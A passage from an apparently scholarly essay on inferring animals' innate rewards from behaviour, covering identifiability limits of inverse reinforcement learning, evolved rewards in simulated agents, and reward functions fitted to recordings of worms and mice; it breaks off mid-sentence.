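Rational expectations is a reasonable assumption for an adult animal that has tried each action thousands of times in a stable place. It can also work well in practice. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which an economic model, fitted only to the control group, accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior. But they call the assumption strong and possibly dubious, and they warn that newer "model-free" methods make it implicitly. These methods use recorded sequences of states and actions in place of an explicit model of the agent's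 beliefs, so a biologist who applies one to an animal assumes that the animal's beliefs match the recorded data.

Experience doesn't always lead to true beliefs. Magnac and Thesmar explain that if everyone in a given situation takes the same action, nobody sees what the alternatives lead to. They solve this by assuming that passing influences make people in the same situation choose differently, so each can learn from the others. This is plausible for some animals, but a solitary animal has few others to watch.

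A young animal on its first foraging trip has no experience of berries. Any expectations it has about them are inherited or learned from its parents, and neither source guarantees the right probability. Some outcomes are also too dangerous to learn about firsthand, such as how often an owl's attack on a mouse is fatal.

Evolution need not have supplied accurate beliefs where experience can't, because natural selection works on what animals do. It would favor all three foragers equally as long as the berries stayed the same. An inherited tendency to overestimate a danger can persist if the animal dislikes the danger less. Selection should favor accuracy more when conditions vary, because an animal with accurate beliefs can adjust better. Even so, some human errors persist. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites findings that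 people underestimate the effect of inertia on moving objects and overestimate their control over chance events, despite a lifetime of practice with both.

Cultural beliefs cause an especially misleading error. Suppose the berries are harmless, but the first forager grew up among people who say that one in ten causes illness. An observer who assumes rational expectations sets the risk to zero and infers that the taste is worth −1, when it is worth 4. The observer mistakes a belief learned from others for an innate dislike. The observer would make the same mistake about the man who avoids shellfish because he thinks it is bad for his heart, if that belief were false.

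### How wrong the assumptions can be

An agent may fail to get what it finds rewarding because it has false beliefs, but also because it forgets, miscalculates or acts on impulse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a reward function into a policy the "planner". They prove that if the planner is completely unknown, every reward function is compatible with every policy. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. An agent that sensibly pursues its rewards behaves identically to one that has the opposite rewards but always acts as a sensible agent would if those rewards were reversed, and the second takes about as long to describe as the first. The main reply is that researchers can narrow down the planner by testing assumptions about it in tasks where they control the rewards, or by learning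 it from data. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough. Learning the planner has proved difficult so far. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues met significant practical problems when they tried to learn the planner and the rewards in separate steps.

Any assumption about the planner will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small error can distort the inferred reward. In the berry example, the error in the inferred taste is the error in the assumed risk times the penalty for illness. If the observer knows that the penalty is 50 but assumes a risk of 0.11 when the forager believes 0.10, they infer a taste of 4.5 instead of 4. If the illness is deadly and the penalty is a million, the same mistake changes the inferred taste by 10,000.

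Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. If the observer's assumptions about what actions lead to differ at all from the animal's beliefs, then under the usual models of choice the error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1. They call an error of 0.5 very large, because the two reward functions are then nearly unrelated. The same is true if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, provided that the animal's actions affect what happens next. Assuming the wrong noise level does much less harm, because under softmax choice it only rescales the inferred rewards.

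Hong and colleagues asked whether these worst cases are typical. They first showed that, for any set of observed actions in a task with continuous actions, they could invent a person who behaved almost exactly as the observer assumed but for whom the inferred reward was badly wrong. This person differed from the assumed one only in having a peculiar pull toward the exact actions in the data, which real people are unlikely to have.

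Hong and colleagues then ruled out such people by assuming that choice probabilities respond smoothly to reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more popular again. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the observer's predicted choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the states the person visits. A better model of behavior therefore gives a tighter limit on the error.

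For false beliefs, they also proved that D is at most 2kRΔ/(1 − γ)², where k is the number of actions, R the largest possible reward and Δ the largest error in the assumed beliefs. Each error is summed over all the possible next states. This limit shrinks to zero as the assumed beliefs become accurate, but it can be very loose for patient animals. The grazer has two actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, so D is at most 400Δ. If the grazer believes that leaving the burrow fails once in a hundred attempts, but the observer assumes it believes leaving never fails, then Δ = 0.02 and the limit on D is 8. That limit rules out almost nothing, because even an observer who predicted the grazer's choices by tossing a coin would have a D of only about 0.09.

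The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more informative about ordinary errors. In one, a simulated agent moved across a grid and slipped in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. It could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer how much more. An agent that underestimated its chance of slipping would set out for the goal even when the waypoint was closer and safer. The observer assumed the agent knew the true chance, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the agent's belief became less accurate.

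In another experiment, ten people played a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer inferred the pad's position more accurately when its model of the pilot shifted from nearly perfect toward an imitation of these players.

In both tasks the observer had to infer a single number, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data could identify it. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, so the two sets of results don't conflict. The experiments are somewhat reassuring for a biologist who already has a short list of an animal's drives and wants to know their strengths. A biologist still trying to discover the drives is closer to the case where small errors can be disastrous.

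### Predicting an agent whose world model is unknown

An observer who knows an agent's rewards may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a different environment, even if the agent has true beliefs about what its actions lead to in its present one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works and how often patients on each have high blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high.

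Two world models fit everything the AI has learned, and they recommend different treatments for the new patients:

| Situation | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|
| Patients seen so far, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure held high, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure held high, second model | 80% | 40% |

In both models, A works for half of the 40 percent of patients whose blood pressure is naturally high, and B works for all of them. The models differ on what would happen to the other 60 percent if a drug raised their blood pressure. Under the first model, A would work for none of them and B for two thirds. Under the second, A would work for all of them and B for none. No patient so far has taken the second drug, so the AI's past decisions are the same under both models.

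The past data still narrow the possibilities a little. Bellot and colleagues measure B's advantage as B's success rate minus A's, which could be anywhere from −1 to 1. In this example, the data limit the advantage the AI may believe B has for the new patients to between −0.4 and 0.8. Since that range includes both positive and negative numbers, an observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues show exactly when the data can rule out at least one choice. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common. For example, an observer could predict more if most past patients had naturally had high blood pressure. But if the agent learns only that its environment has changed, and not how, its past behavior can't rule out any choice.

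The range also widens when the observer's assumptions are less exact. If the AI's beliefs about its present patients may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the advantage of B could be from about −0.55 to 0.88. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own idea of health instead of the recorded outcome. If it considers at least 90 percent of patients with good recorded outcomes to be well, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the recorded outcome, the range is again −1 to 1, and past behavior gives no information about what the AI will prefer for the new patients.

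Bellot and colleagues mention the view that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. A bear without that belief would hibernate too if it found sleep more rewarding in the cold. An observer might tell the two bears apart in a cold winter with plenty of food, if the first bear noticed the food and stayed awake.

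## Simulations of agents whose rewards evolve or are learned from others

The animals in the proofs already have their rewards and beliefs, but a real animal's innate reward shapes what it learns as it grows up. A biologist usually sees only the adult, after this learning has taken place.

Simulations let researchers study this extra step when they already know the innate reward, because they either write it themselves or record it as it evolves. They can then see how much of it shows in behavior. They can also test whether what natural selection favored in a species determines its innate reward. If it did, biologists wouldn't need to infer the reward from behavior, since they often have a good idea of what selection favored.

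### Inherited goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, let goals evolve in a population of simulated creatures that searched a grid for plants, avoided carnivores and could hide in trees. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. The action network chose its movements and changed with experience, while the evaluation network rated the current situation and stayed fixed for life. Whenever a movement led to a higher rating, the creature became more likely to repeat it. The ratings evolved without anyone programming them, because creatures that rated the wrong things highly tended to leave fewer offspring. Populations that both learned and evolved did better than populations that did only one.

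The original paper gave few settings and no statistics, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each type of population. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted 1,075 steps on average, those that learned without inheriting anything 1,015, random walkers 864, and those that evolved without learning 837. Learning without inherited goals therefore produced most of the gain over random walking. Perhaps the exact goals matter little in this world, or perhaps 2,000 steps is too short for selection to improve them much.

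It is also unclear whether the evaluation network contains rewards, and researchers who know how it works describe it differently. A creature learns from the change in its rating, E(next state) − E(current state), which has the form of potential shaping with a discount factor of 1. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo say the network defines the creature's innate goals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, classify it as secondary reward, which in an animal would be learned value.

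If creatures inherit an action network that already moves them toward plants at birth, a bad evaluation network does them little harm, and selection stops removing it. Ackley and Littman called this shielding. The innate reward can then drift away from anything useful while behavior stays much the same.

### Rewards that do better than fitness

Singh and colleagues searched thousands of candidate reward functions for the one that would give a particular learner the highest average fitness across a set of environments. In each trial, an agent started with values close to zero and learned from the candidate reward. The researchers scored the agent's fitness but never showed it the score.

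In one world, food and water lay in two random corners of a 6 × 6 grid. Each step without hunger added 1 to fitness. A meal stopped hunger for only one step, and a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Water had no other effect on fitness. After a drink, the agent became thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and this one did best:

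| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Only meals counted toward fitness, but the best reward also penalized a hungry agent by 0.04 for being thirsty. Every candidate that beat the best meals-only reward had some penalty of this kind, which helped the agent learn to drink. Too large a penalty did harm, because the agent then kept its thirst down and ate less. A biologist who knew how fitness was measured might still have predicted a reward for meals alone.

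In the bottom row, the higher reward for being thirsty after a meal means very little. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it then becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The average reward for a meal is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55, and a flat reward of 0.55 per meal would make eating equally valuable. This is the redistribution of reward among outcomes that Skalse and Abate described, and here it appears in a reward that a search selected for fitness.

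A second world had two boxes with prey inside. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, while the box was half open, or the prey escaped. Fitness was the number of meals. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compared 54,000 rewards under two conditions. In one, the boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. These were the best rewards:

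| Situation | Food throughout life | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

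A box is half open only just after the agent opens it, so the rewards in both columns favor opening boxes. In the second condition, the agent spends its youth opening empty boxes, which an observer would call play, and it is ready when the food arrives. But opening a box when neither is open raises the reward by 0.12 in the first column and by 0.04 in the second, although both conditions used the same measure of fitness.

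### The learner's limits

The best reward also depends on the learner's limitations. Singh and colleagues put an agent in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor. The agent could see a worm only after reaching it, but its world model treated whatever it currently saw as the complete state. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, because it kept expecting food where it had found some before and got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the agent hadn't done recently, the agent ate 408.7.

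In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. With no planning, the agent moved randomly under any reward, so its behavior carried no information about its reward. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, it could always find a route to the worm, and no reward did better than one given only for eating. The extra reward for novelty helped only at planning depths between these two, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. A biologist who overestimates an animal's foresight will therefore expect its innate rewards to be closer to fitness than they are.

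Lifespan can matter just as much. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to its designer, or use them as bait for fish worth 1 each. Fishing is harder to learn because the agent has to carry the worm across the grid without eating it. The best reward function produced agents that ate almost nothing but worms for lifespans up to 25,000 steps, and agents that fished at 26,000. A 4 percent error in estimating the ancestral lifespan could therefore lead a biologist to predict the wrong innate appetite.

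### How tightly fitness constrains reward

Singh and colleagues plotted the fitness of all 3,240 candidates in the food-and-water world but didn't count how many nearly tied. Two other worlds give a better idea of how precise the rewards have to be. In one, the agent couldn't tell apart the two halves of a dark room. In the other, a giant fan blew it away from the worm, which its world model couldn't represent. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights on eating, on places where the model made errors, and on rarely tried actions:

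| Weights on eating, model errors and rare actions | Worms per 1,000 steps, dark room | Worms per 1,000 steps, fan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 (best found for the dark room) | 89.5 | 78.2 |
| 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 (best found for the fan) | 89.6 | 80.6 |
| 0.25, −1, 0.05 (rounded) | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| 1, 0, 0 (eating only) | 13.8 | 33.5 |

The first reward makes eating worth almost a quarter more, relative to the penalty for model errors, than the second does. This makes practically no difference to fitness in the dark room. Selection there would strongly favor a penalty for confusing places, but would only weakly constrain its exact size relative to the reward for eating.

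Selection doesn't always determine whether an agent finds something pleasant or unpleasant. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population whose members needed food to survive and reproduce. Each agent inherited one reward weight for food and one for movement, with random mutations. The food weight became positive, as expected. The movement weight became either slightly negative, like fatigue, or strongly positive, even though moving uses energy and a reward for moving can make an agent forage inefficiently. When the world also contained poor or poisonous food, the rewards for those foods evolved less stably than the reward for normal food.

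In the simulations of *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), prey commonly evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, as one would expect from selection, since an animal can't learn from its own death. In some runs, though, they evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and another for seeing other prey, which made them gather in groups. Inferring an innate fear of predators from the danger alone would therefore usually, but not always, be correct.

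The selection pressure is therefore a good guide to the broad outline of innate reward. It makes a reward for food very likely and rules out rewards that would have left the animal's ancestors starving. Inferring more requires knowing how the ancestors learned, how long they lived and which environments they met. Even then, selection does not directly limit rewards for things the ancestors never encountered. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search through twelve settings of a drive-reduction reward to find those that best helped agents with a set of tasks. When the experimenters later added a free action that reset the agents' needs, learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than agents rewarded only for the task. Drugs that act directly on the brain may be a similar shortcut for animals.

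### An innate reward or an innate expectation

Even an observer who watches an animal learn from birth may be unable to identify its innate reward, because the animal may be born with expectations that affect its behavior in the same way as a reward. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Singh and colleagues also used. After each step, the learner adjusts its value estimate Q(s, a) by a fraction of its prediction error, and it values the next state by the best action available there.

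Take two newborns in the world of the burrow and the field. The bolter expects nothing from any action. The grazer expects 10 from anything it does in the field and nothing from the burrow, which matches the potential function that turned the grazer's rewards into the bolter's. Suppose both have the same three experiences, and each moves its values by half of every error:

| Experience | Grazer's prediction error | Bolter's prediction error |
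|---|---|---|
| Leaves the burrow | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 9 |
| Stays in the field | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Returns to the burrow | 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 10 = −4.95 | −9 + 0.9 × 4.5 − 0 = −4.95 |

Both learners have learned to expect 4.5 from leaving the burrow, as the last row shows. Their errors match every time, and Wiewiora showed by induction that they always will. One learner receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state, while the other starts with Φ(s) added to all its values. If their values have changed by the same amounts so far, the second learner's value for its best next action is higher by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to its error, and its current value is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). The first learner receives these same two terms as reward, so their errors are equal and their values change by the same amount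 again.

In any state s, the two learners' values for every action always differ by the same amount, Φ(s). If choices depend only on differences between actions, as in softmax choice, both learners choose each action with the same probability from their first step to their last. An observer couldn't tell them apart from a complete record from birth, or from a record of their prediction errors. Changing the environment halfway through life wouldn't distinguish them either, because the proof holds for any sequence of experiences, as long as the bolter's 9 is for reaching the field and not for using the exit.

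The same equivalence applies to one of the rewards in the box experiment. When food came late, the best reward that ignored the boxes was 0.5 for having just eaten and −0.01 for being hungry. Singh and colleagues explain that the small penalty makes the agent explore, because each action it tries turns out slightly worse than expected and it moves on to another. With γ = 0.99, a constant potential of 1 adds 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 to every step. The agent would therefore have behaved the same way with rewards of 0.51 for having just eaten and 0 for being hungry, if it had also been born expecting a value of 1 from every action. An observer could explain its behavior by either a penalty for hunger or high inborn expectations.

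It is uncertain how far this extends to animals. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions unrealistically strict and cites a proof that some shaping rewards speed up learners that use a world model. Wiewiora also notes that shaping may have an added benefit when there are too many states to store a separate value for each. There may be expectations that a brain cannot hold at birth but that a reward circuit could imitate.

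The equivalence also covers only rewards that take the form of potential shaping, which a lasting reward for opening boxes does not. Singh and colleagues point out that experience eventually overrides inborn expectations, so an agent that merely expected food in boxes could lose interest during the long empty period. They make a similar case about exploration in real animals. Children explore very soon after birth, and the chance to explore stays rewarding without further pairing with food, while a learned reward fades unless the pairing continues. On this argument, a taste that persists without leading to any other reward is probably innate.

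### Rewards learned from a caregiver

That argument fails if an animal can turn someone else's approval into a reward of its own. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built an agent that does this. It moved around a 5 × 5 grid with a green square and three obstacles. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and a caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square, because moving was still penalized and reaching the square no longer earned a reward.

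The second agent had an additional network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, the agent used the network's predictions as rewards and kept reaching the square as often as before. After growing up with one obstacle, it also learned from these predictions to adapt to grids with five, about as well as an agent that still had the caregiver. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached a goal behind a boulder, and the agent kept moving boulders for that player after the caregiver left.

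An analyst who fitted a reward function to this adult agent would find a reward for green squares or for helping others. Both would accurately describe what the agent now pursues, but neither is innate. The agent started with a penalty for moving, a reward for approval and a mechanism for copying the approval it received. An agent with an innate reward for green squares could end up behaving the same way. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built in the copying mechanism, so their results show that culture could produce adult rewards like this, but not that children learn this way.

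The child in this model also has to infer what it is being praised for. If a caregiver praises it for moving the boulder, it may conclude that moving boulders is good in itself, when the caregiver wanted it to help the other player. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the usual data, the agent found ways to collect its internal reward by moving in loops without reaching the square. Adults may therefore have rewards that evolution did not select for and their parents did not intend.

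### Whether a small genome narrows the candidates

Some people hope to narrow the candidate reward functions using the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each, and it has to specify the whole body. It's too small to list a reward for every situation a person might meet, so innate rewards should be fairly simple, and an observer should prefer simple candidates.

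The first part of this argument is sound, and it makes an inborn reward for a specific melody or bank balance very unlikely. But the rewards that are hard to tell apart are mostly simple. Picking one of the 3,240 rewards in the food-and-water world takes 12 bits, and picking one of the 54,000 in the box world takes 16. If a thousandth of the human genome listed rewards at 16 bits each, it would have room for 375,000 of them. Real rewards also need circuits to detect the right situations, and specifying those probably takes far more bits than specifying the reward values. Even so, the limit set by the genome's capacity is much too loose to choose between the grazer and the bolter.

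Choosing the simpler of two short candidates is no safer. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can fail to distinguish a reward from its opposite, and which reward is simpler depends on the language used to describe them. When written down, a reward for being in the field is simpler than a reward for leaving the burrow combined with a penalty for going back. In a genome, the simpler reward is the one that takes fewer instructions to build, and a circuit that detects the sudden increase in light on leaving the burrow might take fewer than one that recognizes a field.

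A simple innate mechanism can also produce complex adult rewards. A tendency to copy whatever a caregiver praises might require few genes, yet it could lead people to like almost any custom their culture develops.

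## Reward functions fitted to recordings of animals

To fit a reward function to a real animal, a biologist has to settle what the proofs left open by choosing which features of a situation make up the animal's state, assuming a world model and restricting the form of the reward. A computer then searches the permitted reward functions for the one that makes the recorded behavior most probable. Most researchers also set aside part of the recording, often a fifth, to test how well the fitted reward function predicts the behavior in that part.

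### Worms on a temperature gradient

The roundworm *C. elegans* remembers the temperature at which it has been living. On a plate that is warmer at one end, it heads for that temperature if it had plenty of food there and avoids it if it starved there. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, tracked groups of 80 to 150 worms for an hour on such plates. All the worms had lived at 20°C, and the plates covered 14–20°C, 17–23°C or 20–26°C.

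A worm can't know where it is on the plate, so the researchers defined its state as the current temperature and the rate at which that temperature is changing. Their world model is inertia. A worm that makes no effort keeps going as before, apart from random noise, so the temperature goes on rising or falling at about the same rate. Steering away from this course has a cost, which grows with the difference between the steered and unsteered probabilities. The reward depends only on the state. From these assumptions it follows that

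π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

where p is the probability that an unsteered worm moves from state s to state s′, π is the probability for the real worm, and v is the value of a state. Yamaguchi and colleagues searched for the v that best explained the recordings, with a penalty for large differences between neighboring states. The reward is then r(s) = v(s) − log Σ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′)), where the sum is over next states.

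The fit for well-fed worms had two parts. They favored rising temperatures below 20°C and falling temperatures above it, which took them efficiently to 20°C. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, whatever the temperature. Starved worms kept only the second habit, and they left the region around 20°C without using the rate of temperature change.

Several tests supported this description. A model that included the rate of temperature change predicted held-out movements of fed worms better than one with temperature alone. Simulated worms that started at 15, 20 or 25°C gathered near 20°C, as real ones do. When the researchers destroyed the AFD neurons, which respond to the rate of change, the part of the fit that depended on this rate disappeared.

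But the inferred values depend heavily on the assumed behavior of an unsteered worm. Suppose a worm can either stay at the same temperature or move somewhere warmer, and it stays 80 percent of the time. If an unsteered worm would stay half the time, the state at the same temperature must be worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than the warmer one, but if an unsteered worm would also stay 80 percent of the time, the two states are worth the same. In general, the predicted behavior doesn't change if one multiplies p(s′|s) by exp(g(s′)) for any function g, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and subtracts g from v.

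This matters most for the habit of following a constant temperature. A worm that turns at random gradually loses its heading, which by itself pulls the rate of temperature change toward zero. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared their fit with fits to 1,000 shuffled recordings that kept the original autocorrelation. The pattern was stronger in the real data, so random turning is probably not the whole explanation. The rest could still come from how a worm's body moves, and the worm may not find constant temperatures rewarding at all.

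### Mice in a labyrinth

Mice have more motives than worms, and a mouse's motives can change within seconds. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) analyzed Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten thirsty mice could drink at a port in one dead end. Ten others had not been deprived of water, and their labyrinth had no port. Each mouse could enter and leave the labyrinth freely for seven hours, and at each location it could stay, go left, go right or turn back.

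The assumed world model was the true layout of the labyrinth. The reward depended only on location, but it could change during a trip:

rₜ(s) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each u is a "goal map" that gives every location a reward, and each α is a weight that changes slowly with time. The modeled mouse chooses actions by softmax and plans as if its present rewards would last forever, so it never heads home in anticipation of being tired later.

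Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering program to select about 200 similar trips from each group, fitted the model to 80 percent of them and predicted the rest. Two maps were enough for each group. For the thirsty mice, one map assigned reward to the water port and the other to home. The port was more rewarding than home at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The other mice had a home map and an "explore" map. In the explore map, the reward was very low at home, very high at one location near home, and present at many other locations. In both groups, the model predicted held-out trips far better than two methods that assume a fixed reward.

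Ashwood and colleagues attribute the decline in the reward for water to satiation and fatigue. But Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) mention in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* that a mouse could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that had learned this would have no reason to wait at the port after a drink, even if it was still thirsty. Ashwood and colleagues' model can represent an empty port only as a lower reward for being there, so what the mouse had learned would appear as a change in motivation.

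Later models replace gradual change with sudden switches between goals. In a 2024 model by Zhu and colleagues, the next goal depends only on the present one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), by Ke and colleagues, lets both the rewards and the switches depend on what the animal did recently. Tracking this history quickly becomes unwieldy, because even two successive locations in the labyrinth give 127² = 16,129 combinations. Sheng and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to learn a summary of each trip so far.

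The researchers divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps and predicted each fifth of the data from the rest. The average log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the 2025 model. If these are natural logarithms per step, the two models typically gave the mouse's actual move probabilities of about 52 and 48 percent. With three goals, the fit again produced water, home and exploration. Predictions kept improving as the researchers allowed more goals, though only slightly beyond four. They chose three partly because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and partly for comparison with the earlier model, so the number of goals is not a count of the mouse's drives.

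Sheng and colleagues also tested their model on a simulated agent that became more likely to abandon its goal each time it hit a barrier. The model tracked this growing frustration closely. But an agent whose goal never changed might also turn back after several barriers, if each one made it more certain that the way was blocked.

In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) represent an animal's objectives as internal rewards that can switch suddenly or change gradually with experience. They infer both the rewards and the policies that follow from them. In mice hunting crickets, they found a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, they traced how the rewards changed as the animals learned. The fitted models predicted held-out actions and also generated long stretches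 of behavior that shared key features with the animals' own. Generating behavior is a harder test than predicting one step at a time, because small errors can accumulate.

Since the fitted rewards in the cued labyrinth changed as the mice learned, they probably contain learned value as well as innate reward.

### What held-out predictions can test

The usual score for a held-out recording is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each action the animal took. To calculate it, one needs only the policy. Observationally equivalent rewards therefore get the same score, as five explanations of the animal beside the field illustrate:

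| Explanation | Predicted chance of choosing the field | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Grazer: 1 per step in the field, γ = 0.9 | 71% | −0.60 |
| Less patient grazer: 1.8 per step in the field, γ = 0.5 | 71% | −0.60 |
| Bolter: 9 for leaving the burrow, −9 for returning, γ = 0.9 | 71% | −0.60 |
| Log-probability reward, any γ | 71% | −0.60 |
| The animal tosses a coin | 50% | −0.69 |

Enough held-out data from the same setting would rule out the coin, but would never separate the other four.

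Held-out prediction is still useful because it exposes models that have memorized the noise in a recording, and it can show which information an animal uses. The worm and labyrinth studies both produced findings about policies. The success of the two-variable worm model is good evidence that fed worms respond to the rate of temperature change, and the labyrinth results show that mice choose differently at the same location at different times.

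In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) first fit a model to predict an animal's actions, then calculate rewards from it. They represent the value of each action as a weighted sum of "motifs", which are features learned from how an animal's actions change its state, and choose the weights that best predict the animal's actions. They then calculate the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of each action. In a simulated grid with nine tasks, the calculated rewards resembled the true ones, but potential shaping would change the rewards without changing the predictions.

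Since prediction can't choose among equivalent rewards, an assumption has to do so in each study:

| Study | Assumed world model | What picks out one reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Inertia with random noise | Reward depends only on temperature and its rate of change, and steering has a fixed form of cost |
| Ashwood and colleagues | The true maze, with present rewards lasting forever | Reward depends only on location, up to a constant, with a preference for small rewards and slow changes |
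| Sheng and colleagues | Known or estimated effects of each action | A few fixed goals, each with the reward that a least-squares calculation returns |
| Wang and colleagues | Effects of actions estimated from the recordings | Rewards and action values are weighted sums of the same motifs |

These assumptions also affect what researchers conclude about patience. Ashwood and colleagues tried many discount factors and kept the one that gave the best held-out predictions. If they had allowed a separate reward for each action in each state, any discount factor could have predicted equally well. They could use the recordings to choose between discount factors only because they assumed that mice get rewards for places and not for movements. The explore map depends on the same assumption. If a mouse enjoyed the act of leaving home, as the bolter does, the method would still produce a map of rewarding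 places.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

The labyrinth studies assume that a mouse knows what its actions lead to. Inverse rational control allows an animal's beliefs to be false, but still assumes that it acts sensibly on them. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues call such an animal "rational but not optimal" in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020).

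*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) demonstrated the method on a simulated forager with two feeding boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears again at random. A colored light on each box unreliably indicates whether it holds food. The forager can wait, walk between the boxes or press a button to open the one beside it. The reward is 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing the button and −0.2 for each of the two steps between the boxes. Resting at the midpoint earns 0.2, representing the pleasure of grooming.

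Wu and colleagues deliberately gave the forager false beliefs:

| | True value | Forager's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears, box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Chance per step that food appears, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears, box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Chance per step that food disappears, box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Color setting q₁ | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Color setting q₂ | 0.60 | 0.66 |

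The further apart the two color settings are, the more informative the lights, so this forager trusts the lights slightly too much.

The researchers start by guessing all the unknown numbers, which describe the forager's beliefs and costs. From these they calculate how confident the forager should be that food is available after each color it sees and each box it opens. This confidence serves as the forager's state. They then find the best action for every level of confidence, using softmax choice to allow for mistakes. With the recorded actions, they estimate how confident the forager probably was at each moment, then adjust the guessed numbers to make those actions more likely. They repeat these last two steps until the fit stops improving.

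Beliefs and costs can partly substitute for each other here, as they did for the foragers with the berries. After opening box 1, the forager knows that the box is empty. If we ignore the lights, the chance that food is there n steps later is

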